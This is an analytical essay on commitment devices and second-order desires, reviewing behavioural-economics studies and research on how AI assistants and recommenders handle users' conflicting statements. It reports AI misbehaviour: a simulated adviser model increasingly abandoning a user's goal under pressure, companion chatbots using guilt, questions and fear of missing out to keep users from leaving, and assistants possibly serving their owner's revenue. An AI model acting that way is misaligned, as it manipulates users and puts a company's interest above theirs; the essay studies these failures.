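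Suchy and Toussaert plan a test that could separate considered requests for commitment from errors. Participants on a five-day diet that restricts meat and carbohydrates say which of seven versions of a food-ordering website they would like to use. The versions differ only in which meal categories they show, so preferring a shorter menu counts as wanting commitment. Each person ranks the versions, prices them and chooses between pairs of them, then repeats all three tasks. If the same people want the same restrictions in every task and both times, their requests probably express a settled view. Adding restrictions that nobody on a diet should want, like the gym contracts for staying away, would help detect people who say yes to everything.

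Alice's request is better evidence of what she wants than the gym members' contracts are in one respect, because she thought of it herself without being offered a contract. If an app presented "refuse my late-night orders" as a box to tick, users would probably make many more such requests, but each would be weaker evidence of what the user wants.

### Whether people are glad to have been bound

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports a UK survey of 565 people with the condition, of whom 463 (82%) favoured such directives. Among those in favour, 89% gave as their main reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Another 12% of respondents rejected the idea, some because they thought their judgement when unwell was still valid.

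That is strong evidence of a considered view, because the respondents knew the condition from experience and explained their answers in their own words. It doesn't show that they would be glad to have been bound. British law has no equivalent of the Dutch directive, so they were mostly judging a proposal. They had also chosen to answer the survey, which people with no patience for psychiatry are less likely to do.

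Even where self-binding directives exist, data on their outcomes would be hard to interpret. De Jong and colleagues (2016) combined four randomised trials of advance statements, in which psychiatric patients record their wishes for future care, and found 23% fewer compulsory admissions among patients who had them. For most advance statements, that is a success. But in a self-binding directive the patient requests early compulsory admission, so a fall in admissions could mean either that the directive prevented crises or that nobody acted on it. It would be more useful to know what share of patients renew their directive after doctors have used it. A patient who signs again while well is both judging the last use in hindsight and making a new commitment. An informative study would have to follow everyone who signs, including those who leave treatment and those whose directive nobody used.

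John, however, argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment can harm people who choose the wrong contract, and that they frequently do. Her field experiment, also in the Philippines, offered randomly chosen low-income people a savings account with fixed instalments. Clients designed their own savings plan and set their own penalty for breaking it. The offer raised bank savings substantially on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money.

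One possible explanation is that they set their penalties too low. The gym study has numbers that show how this can happen. Carrera and colleagues estimate that members on average gave everything after the present a weight β of 0.55, but believed that their future selves would give it 0.84. Suppose that exercise costs such a person 7 units today and brings 8 units tomorrow, and that any penalty falls due today. Beforehand, she expects exercising on the day to feel like

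−7 + 0.84 × 8 = −0.28

A penalty of 0.5 therefore looks like enough to get her out of the house. On the day itself, exercising is worth

−7 + 0.55 × 8 = −2.6

She would rather pay the 0.5 penalty than leave home, so she stays and pays. Without a contract, she would have stayed at home for free. A penalty above 2.6 would have got her to go. Someone who believed her β was 1 would have seen no need for a penalty and so would have lost nothing. The contract therefore hurts the person with partial self-knowledge.

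Carrera and colleagues estimate that contracts to visit the gym more often left the average person who took one worse off, by the equivalent of $7.91 with the 8-visit target, $18.69 with the 12-visit target and $10.51 with the 16-visit target. Their model produces these losses even though it treats skipping the gym out of present focus as a harm people do to themselves, which favours commitment. The contracts did increase attendance, by 3.51 visits among members randomly given the conditional payment for 12 visits. But a substantial fraction missed the target and forfeited $80, and others put off going and then crammed in visits towards the end. In the model, a plain payment for each visit, set to produce the same average increase, did more good.

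The harm in both studies came from the penalty, and an assistant that declines to order a burger charges no penalty. These results are a reason to be wary of assistants that hold a user's money, but they have less bearing on assistants that only withhold help. They also don't show that people regret being bound, since John's clients might have said the attempt was worth the fee.

A more recent study, *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026), used access instead of money. It describes an online web-development course in India that opened only during two-hour slots the student had booked. A student who used a whole slot earned the right to book another on the same day. Over 25 days, 317 students made 1,862 bookings that the researchers could assess. They turned up for 86.8% of these, meaning they were active for more than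 a minute, and studied for at least half the slot in 54.9%.

Among 180 students who were active both before and after the booking scheme began, average study days per week rose from 1.01 to 1.33. The researchers did not randomise anyone, and the students who adopted booking may have been about to study more anyway. Across all 810 students who took both this course and an earlier one without booking, the difference was close to zero, which the researchers attribute to the many students who had finished before the scheme started. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which Baker, Evans and Dee invited some of 18,043 online students to schedule their lecture time in advance. The invitation made no difference to how long students persisted, but it wasn't binding, so the two results don't contradict each other.

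It is also unclear how many of the Indian students were asking to be bound, because booking was the only way into the course and 87.5% of bookings were for the same day, when the temptation to do something else was already fairly close. Students kept 88.8% of same-day bookings, 73.6% of those made a day ahead, and 62.5% of those made two days ahead, though there were only 16 bookings in the last group. Present bias predicts this pattern, which suggests that people don't always do what they planned, even under a strict commitment device.

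Attendance doesn't show whether students are glad they were bound, because a student can turn up on time and resent it. In the missing experiment, researchers would start with people who have all asked to be bound and grant the request to a random half. Months later, they would ask everyone whether they would make the request again, both at a calm moment and at a tempting one, because the two answers may differ.

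### Better off by whose standard

To measure whether commitment benefits people, researchers must first decide which of people's choices reveal what is good for them. Most have relied on the choices people make in advance. Sadoff and colleagues say this is simply tradition, and they calculated their results in three ways.

They estimated how much people valued features of food when choosing in advance from the groceries each customer ordered ahead, and when choosing on the spot from the groceries customers ended up with after the swaps. Judged by the advance valuations, the typical customer who swapped lost about 5% of the value of the delivery, but judged by the on-the-spot valuations she gained about the same amount, a near-even conflict like the one between calm and tempted Alice.

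The third standard used only foods that customers either chose both times or passed over both times. The idea comes from Bernheim and Rangel, who refuse to rank two options when a person's choices conflict. Sadoff and colleagues went further, using the consistent choices to estimate what people value in food generally and then applying that estimate to the foods on which choices conflicted. If a customer orders spinach and oranges and later keeps them, that is some evidence about whether she was right to order the carrots she later gave up. By this standard, half of the customers who swapped were worse off for it.

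This method is attractive because it arbitrates between two selves without simply picking one. But it assumes that people value the disputed foods by the same features as the undisputed ones. If a craving for crisps has nothing to do with how someone feels about oranges, we can't learn much about the craving from the undisputed choices.

Sadoff and colleagues then estimated how three policies would affect their customers.

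| Policy | Customers affected | Worse off by their advance preferences | Worse off by their immediate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment to anyone who wants it | About 20% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| Make everyone choose in advance | About 45% | About 15% | About 30% |
| Make only those choose in advance who lose by swapping on the third standard | About 20% | 0.2% | 7% |

Offering people the chance to commit to their orders made no detectable difference to what they ate, because most of those who accepted would have kept their orders anyway. The third policy does best on both measures, but it is untried and would require someone to decide whether each customer's swaps were mistakes. Giving a learner that job would restore the freedom of interpretation that a fixed rule takes away.

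Serving a person's ideals does not require binding her. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta and colleagues built two kinds of recommender, one tuned to each person's actual preferences and one to the preferences that person ideally wanted to have. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, those who got recommendations based on their ideals clicked somewhat less but were more likely to feel better off and to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

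This is the most direct evidence that a system can serve second-order desires and have people like the result. The experiment was large and randomly assigned people to the two recommenders, whereas most studies of binding do not randomize requests. Its main weakness is that it relies on people's own reports of whether they are better off. A person who has just told researchers that she wants to read more about science has some reason to approve of a page full of science, whether or not she reads it. The fall in clicks is consistent with either a real benefit or this kind of approval. A stronger test would let people use each recommender for several months and then choose between them on an ordinary evening, when they are tired.

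In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) observed behaviour over a longer period. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random group of them an app for setting daily limits on their use of other apps. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. This group spent about 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps than the control group, a difference of 16%. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

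The 22 minutes are solid evidence that people want limits and will live with them. They also remove part of the doubt that the gym contracts raise, because someone who ticked the box by mistake could have dropped the limit later. The 31% is calculated by treating what people want in advance as the standard, so it can't be used to show that the advance preference deserves that role.

### Repeating what others approve of

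There are far fewer studies of second-order desires than of commitment. *Through the looking glass of choice*, a psychology dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, observes that choices can hide conflicts between the preferences people have and the ones they wish they had. It proposes a way to measure this gap and offers initial evidence that the measure works.

The same dissertation gives a reason to be careful with the answers. In another set of studies, people exaggerated their self-control when the person watching might later be their partner in a cooperative task. Self-control makes someone look reliable, so people gain by claiming it. These studies covered reports about self-control, not wishes about desires, but saying "I wish I didn't want to smoke" also makes a good impression. Liu (2025), a psychologist at the same university, lists papers on second-order preferences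 and on self-control under observation as still in preparation, so this research is at an early stage.

We don't yet know whether people perform in this way for an AI assistant. Users might be franker with it than with a doctor, because it can't become their partner in a cooperative task in the usual sense. But a user who suspects that her employer or family can read the conversation may still have a reason to perform.

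Listeners have their own biases about such statements. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, the philosopher Knobe (2024) summarises experiments on which desires people regard as part of someone's "true self". When told that Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't, most people think the craving isn't really hers, which is consistent with Frankfurt's view. In a reversed case, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, who all use the drug. Frankfurt's reasoning implies that the aversion isn't really hers, yet people tend to see it as part of her true self.

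According to Knobe, when people judge which of someone's conflicting desires is more truly her own, they side with the one they think is good, and her second-order desire has little to do with it. To remove the influence of their views about what is good, he describes a student torn between two subjects, neither better than the other. She stays up at night reading about the first, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to study the second and wishes she could stop wanting the first. He reports that most people regard her unreflective passion for the first subject as more truly hers. Knobe's post gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large these effects are.

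The findings weaken the arguments based on Frankfurt's unwilling addict and on Huckleberry Finn. The addict example seems convincing partly because readers disapprove of drug addiction, and Huckleberry Finn seems convincing as an objection partly because they approve of helping Jim. Neither reaction shows much about whether second-order desires have authority in general. Popular opinion about the true self doesn't settle that either, since a philosopher could hold that the student ought to follow her reflective judgement, whatever most people say about who she really is.

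The bias would matter if developers asked people to rate how well an assistant handled a user's conflicting desires. Raters would probably score it higher for siding with the smoker's wish to quit and lower for siding with Sandra's wish to start using heroin. Most of us would be content with both ratings, but an assistant trained on them would learn what the raters approve of, and it could then describe its decisions as respect for what the user wants to want.

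To find out how far people's second-order desires are their own, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. They could ask them about a habit they wish they could change, sometimes in private and sometimes in front of someone whose opinion matters to them, in the morning and late at night, and again a year later. They could include habits that nobody praises or condemns, such as a taste for one kind of music over another. Then they could offer something that takes effort and that no one else will see, such as a free course that weakens the habit. If people still expressed the wish in private and took the course, it would be hard to dismiss the wish as politeness. If most wishes faded in private, a learner would do better to treat "I wish I didn't want this" as a reason to ask more, and not yet as an instruction.

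## What deployed systems do with conflicting statements

Companies that run AI assistants can't wait for better studies, because their users contradict themselves every day. Some publish rules for how their models should behave, and the rules differ on what to do for someone like Alice.

### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's rules for its models, called the Model Spec. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from the developer who builds an app on its model, or from the user, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Alice's two messages have the same authority because both come from the user. For conflicts within a level, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, says that explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones. Both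 of Alice's messages are explicit, so the later one governs and she gets her burger. The commentary's summary has no separate rule for commitment requests.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories of harm. It gives self-harm and violence as examples of harmful instructions, and ordering a burger resembles neither.

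The levels of authority let Alice bind herself, but only through the developer. An app could copy her breakfast rule into the developer's instructions, which outrank anything she types at night. A delivery company could equally tell the assistant, in its own instructions, to always take the latest order.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, puts more weight on a person's longer-term interests. Anthropic writes that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". But it also wants its model, Claude, to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. The first idea seems to favour Alice's message about her health, and the second favours doing what she asks now. Anthropic generally prefers training good judgement to setting strict rules, so its approach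 is closest to weighing all the statements as evidence.

An assistant that uses judgement can consider things that a rule about the order of statements ignores, such as news from Alice's doctor, but it can also interpret her statements in its own favour. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem, saying that firm rules make more sense when their absence "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". An assistant that earns money from burgers seems to be such a case. A rule that later instructions override earlier ones is easy to audit, but it doesn't stop the assistant from choosing when to prompt her for a new instruction.

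### Ten rounds of pushback

Models don't always behave as their developers' rules require. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests one kind of conflict with GoalPref-Bench, 250 scenarios in which a person's immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. In one scenario, intense workouts conflict with avoiding injury.

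Two copies of the language model Qwen3 235B discussed each scenario for ten rounds. One played an adviser, with instructions to help the person reach the goal. Its instructions also included facts that the person didn't know and a reason agreeing with the person would be tempting, such as better reviews. The other played the person, who resisted any advice that took effort and kept asking for an easier way. After each reply, a third model judged whether the adviser had put the preference ahead of the goal.

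The adviser gave way more often as the conversation went on. Kelley and Riedl estimate that each round multiplied the odds of giving way by about 1.4 (a log-odds increase of 0.35). Nine further rounds would multiply them by about 23. An adviser that gave way in 5% of its first replies (an invented figure) would give way in about 55% of its tenth replies.

In some conversations, the adviser also received a short profile of the person, with details such as age, job and personality. The profile alone made no detectable difference. But when the simulated person drew on it to argue from personal experience, the log-odds of giving way rose by 1.53, which multiplies the odds by about 4.6. That would raise a 5% chance to about 20%.

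An adviser is sometimes right to give way to personal experience. If Alice says that every strict diet she has tried ended in a week of binge eating, a good adviser should change the plan. The simulated people made up their experiences to win the argument, but the adviser had no way to detect this. The steady rise over the rounds looks more like an effect of repeated pressure, though later rounds may also have contained new arguments.

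Giving a model more information about a user also does not always make it more compliant. In a separate test, nine models answered one-off requests for personal advice, with and without a profile of the user. A judge compared each pair of answers and found the one written with the profile more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The answers written with the profile tended to challenge the user's view more, but also to be more emotionally validating.

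The ten-round result comes from a single 2025 model, Qwen3 235B, and involved no real users. The judge could answer only yes or no, so it could not record a compromise such as offering Alice a healthier version of her meal. The scenarios also assume the long-term goal should take priority. If a real person decided after ten rounds that she would rather enjoy her dinner, an adviser that respected her decision would fail the test.

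### Conflicts in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations, so they may have to reconcile statements a user made months apart. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a test made up of 541 cases in which notes about an invented person conflict and nothing in them resolves the conflict. In 193 cases, the answer depends on a context that the user doesn't mention. In 227, different sources disagree. In the other 121, the person keeps going back and forth, such as by taking up a habit, abandoning it and trying again. In each case, the user then makes an ordinary request, such as for help with an exercise routine.

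Because these cases have no correct answer, Yang and colleagues scored how the models dealt with the conflict. A response could earn up to 4 points for each of five things: identifying the conflict, explaining it, matching its confidence to the evidence, asking a useful question, and staying faithful to the notes. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used two others as judges. The average totals, out of 20, were as follows.

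| Type of conflict | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on context | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Sources disagree | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Person goes back and forth | 10.81 | 10.14 |

The models did worst on people most like the exerciser who keeps making and abandoning plans. In these cases they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for staying faithful to the notes, but only 0.65 to 1.03 for matching their confidence to the evidence and 0.65 to 0.69 for asking a useful question. They accurately described a history of stopping and starting, then recommended a fixed plan as if the person would keep to it.

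These scores are rough. When two people scored a sample of responses, they came within one point of each other 86% of the time, but two people scoring at random on the 0-to-4 scale would do so 52% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tried simple rules. One always followed the latest note in the back-and-forth cases, and another followed the majority of notes when the answer depended on context. The majority rule produced a tie in 28% of its cases. The researchers conclude that fixed rules are not enough because they always commit to one answer and discard the reasons for the conflict. But "latest wins" was bound to do badly on a test that gives points for caution and questions, and the researchers caution that the comparison is not a general ranking of policies. It doesn't show that users would be worse off under "latest wins". It also has little bearing on a rule that the user wrote herself,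 because if Alice has told her assistant which message to follow, the assistant can resolve the conflict.

In their alternative, the model first identifies what is unresolved and chooses one of six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial that the person can easily reverse. It then writes a reply to match. For people who go back and forth, it tended to suggest a trial. The method made three models better at matching their confidence to the evidence, although Gemini lost about as much elsewhere as it gained. A trial seems sensible for someone who has abandoned three exercise plans. But the method also lets the assistant choose how to handle each conflict, so it would be safer with an assistant that has nothing to gain from the answer.

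An assistant may also never see the conflict. In another part of the study, memory software wrote the notes from long series of conversations. One system, Letta, preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, while another, MemOS, did so in only 46.2%. If such software kept a record of Alice's burger orders but lost her request to refuse them, the assistant would have no reason to question a new order.

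### Old preferences and new requests

*Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) examines a milder conflict, between a writing preference in a user's profile and her current request. The study gave three recent models 64 rewriting tasks and paired each task with four preferences, one of which contradicted an explicit requirement of the request.

In these direct conflicts, the models followed the request in 524 of 576 responses, or 91%. In 21 responses, a model broke a requirement and expressed the stored preference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 19 of these, Gemini-3.5-Flash 2, and GPT-5.6-luna none. For example, DeepSeek turned two speakers' words into indirect speech when the request was to quote them exactly. Without the profile, the models had met the requirements of all the tasks involved, which suggests but doesn't prove that the stored preference caused the failures.

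A stored preference can also make a response worse without breaking any requirement. A user may ask for a room-change announcement that gives the new location and time first, while her stored preference is to begin with the reason for the move. When a preference competed with a task goal in this way, the models met the requirements and expressed the preference in 70% of responses. But those responses averaged 4.45 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.87 for matched responses where the preference fitted the task.

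These models mostly follow the latest explicit request, and Ji and colleagues count that as correct. Kelley and Riedl would fail an adviser for following an immediate preference, and Yang and colleagues would mark down a model that committed to either side. Training a model to do well on one of these tests could therefore make it worse at another. Each standard makes sense for its own cases. For example, a user who likes conversational prose has not asked to be refused a formal letter when she needs one, so Ji and colleagues can treat her request as final. To learn how models treat commitments, they would have to add profiles in which the user asks the model to refuse a particular later request.

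### How a well-meaning platform goes wrong

Recommender systems usually work from what people do, with few or no statements from them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what would happen if such a platform were run only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may want someone to take the bowl away.

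Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each video, system 1 takes over with probability p and she watches the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Each video is worth v on average to system 2 until she has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each video. Further videos are then worth nothing to system 2. Watching a video always means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

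On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before she has had enough. If system 1's interventions are independent of that, it then keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p). The expected length of her visit and its benefit to system 2 are therefore

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The platform measures only the length. In an example with invented numbers, v is 2, W is 1, and the platform tries two changes.

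| | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Videos that stay worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen her visits by half, so the platform would rate them equally. If it made the videos even more tempting, raising p to 0.9, she would lose more from each visit than she gained. She would foresee this and stop opening the app. Her visits would grow longer until p reached about 0.83, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

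In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) adds that quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly from the quick reactions, even if nobody intended it to.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is a choice of standpoint, like Strotz's preference for judgements made at a distance. They advise platforms to find out which content is more like chips and which is more like salad, and they argue that even a small amount of additional data could help. They don't conclude that platforms should remove everything tempting, since a host who refills the salad bowl does no harm.

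### What it takes to steer a recommender

A user who notices the problem could try to correct it herself. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to think. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. The streaming service favors the singer because the listener then stays on for longer. The listener controls whether she starts listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. To show the service what she wants, she has to decline songs she would enjoy.

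Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, and that she discounts each further step by γ. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 at every step, worth 8/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once and the service then switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and 10 at every later step, worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

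(value of calm music) / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Here the threshold is 10/2, or 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10 steps. Someone who plans fewer steps ahead than the threshold accepts the singer every time, and the service keeps playing her. The threshold applies when so many more listeners want the singer that listeners like this one can't influence what the service plays by default.

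A button for showing disinterest would make this easier, even if pressing it took some effort. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music, the button lowers the threshold from 5 steps to 3.5 under Shirali's formula. She doesn't have to turn down as many songs because pressing the button shows the service what kind of listener she is.

Shirali's mathematical result assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the service knows their strategies. Real users know less, so steering is probably harder than the formula implies. The burden is also heaviest for people who plan only a few steps ahead, and they are the most likely to give in to the singer.

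### Answering a goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that play a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what six of them, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, do when a user wants to leave. The researchers had a language model chat with each app for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and checked them for emotional manipulation.

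"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" sorts chatbots' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes into six types. Some chatbots implied that they would be hurt if the user left, some pressed the user with questions, some played on the user's fear of missing out, and some carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

A goodbye is about as clear as a latest statement can be, so an app that ignores it is not following the rule that later instructions override earlier ones. A user who had only been enjoying the chat never asked to be kept there, either. Most of these replies are a form of shaping, because they try to get the user to say something else rather than reinterpret what she said. This part of the study used simulated users, so it shows how the apps reply but not how real people respond.

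### Yielding to the user or serving the owner

An assistant that places Alice's order may be yielding to her or serving the company that sells the burger, and we can't tell which from her case alone. Suppose another customer, Ben, orders a burger in the morning for that evening and then asks at dinner time to cancel it. The company would like to keep his order too.

| How the assistant works | Alice ruled out burgers and now orders one | Ben ordered a burger and now cancels |
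|---|---|---|
| It follows the latest statement | Places the order | Cancels the order |
| It follows the earliest statement | Refuses the order | Keeps the order |
| It serves the company | Places the order | Keeps the order |

GoalPref-Bench contains only cases like Alice's, in which the user's pressure and the company's interest both favour giving way, and the adviser's instructions mention both. Kelley and Riedl's results are good evidence that a model can yield, but they can't show whether the prospect of better reviews contributed. It would help to leave the passage about reviews out of the instructions in half the conversations, and to add scenarios in which the user pushes for something that costs the company money.

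The goodbyes are more like Ben's case, because the user's latest statement goes against the interest of a company that profits from longer conversations. Resisting a goodbye is therefore better evidence that a system serves its owner than giving way to Alice would be. But a chatbot that has learned from fiction and human conversation may instead be imitating a clingy friend, without any training to keep people talking. Researchers could compare apps that charge by the message with apps that charge a flat fee, where longer conversations add costs but no revenue. If only the apps that charge by the message resisted goodbyes, imitation would be a poor explanation.

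A platform that sincerely misreads long visits as happiness and one that knowingly profits from impulse could show Alice the same videos, so a recommender's behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of platform runs it. Either platform can create an influence incentive, because both reward their systems for longer visits. But they would probably respond differently to evidence like the experiment in which recommendations based on people's ideals got fewer clicks and left users feeling better off. The well-meaning platform would have a reason to change its rankings, while a platform paid by the click would lose money by doing so.
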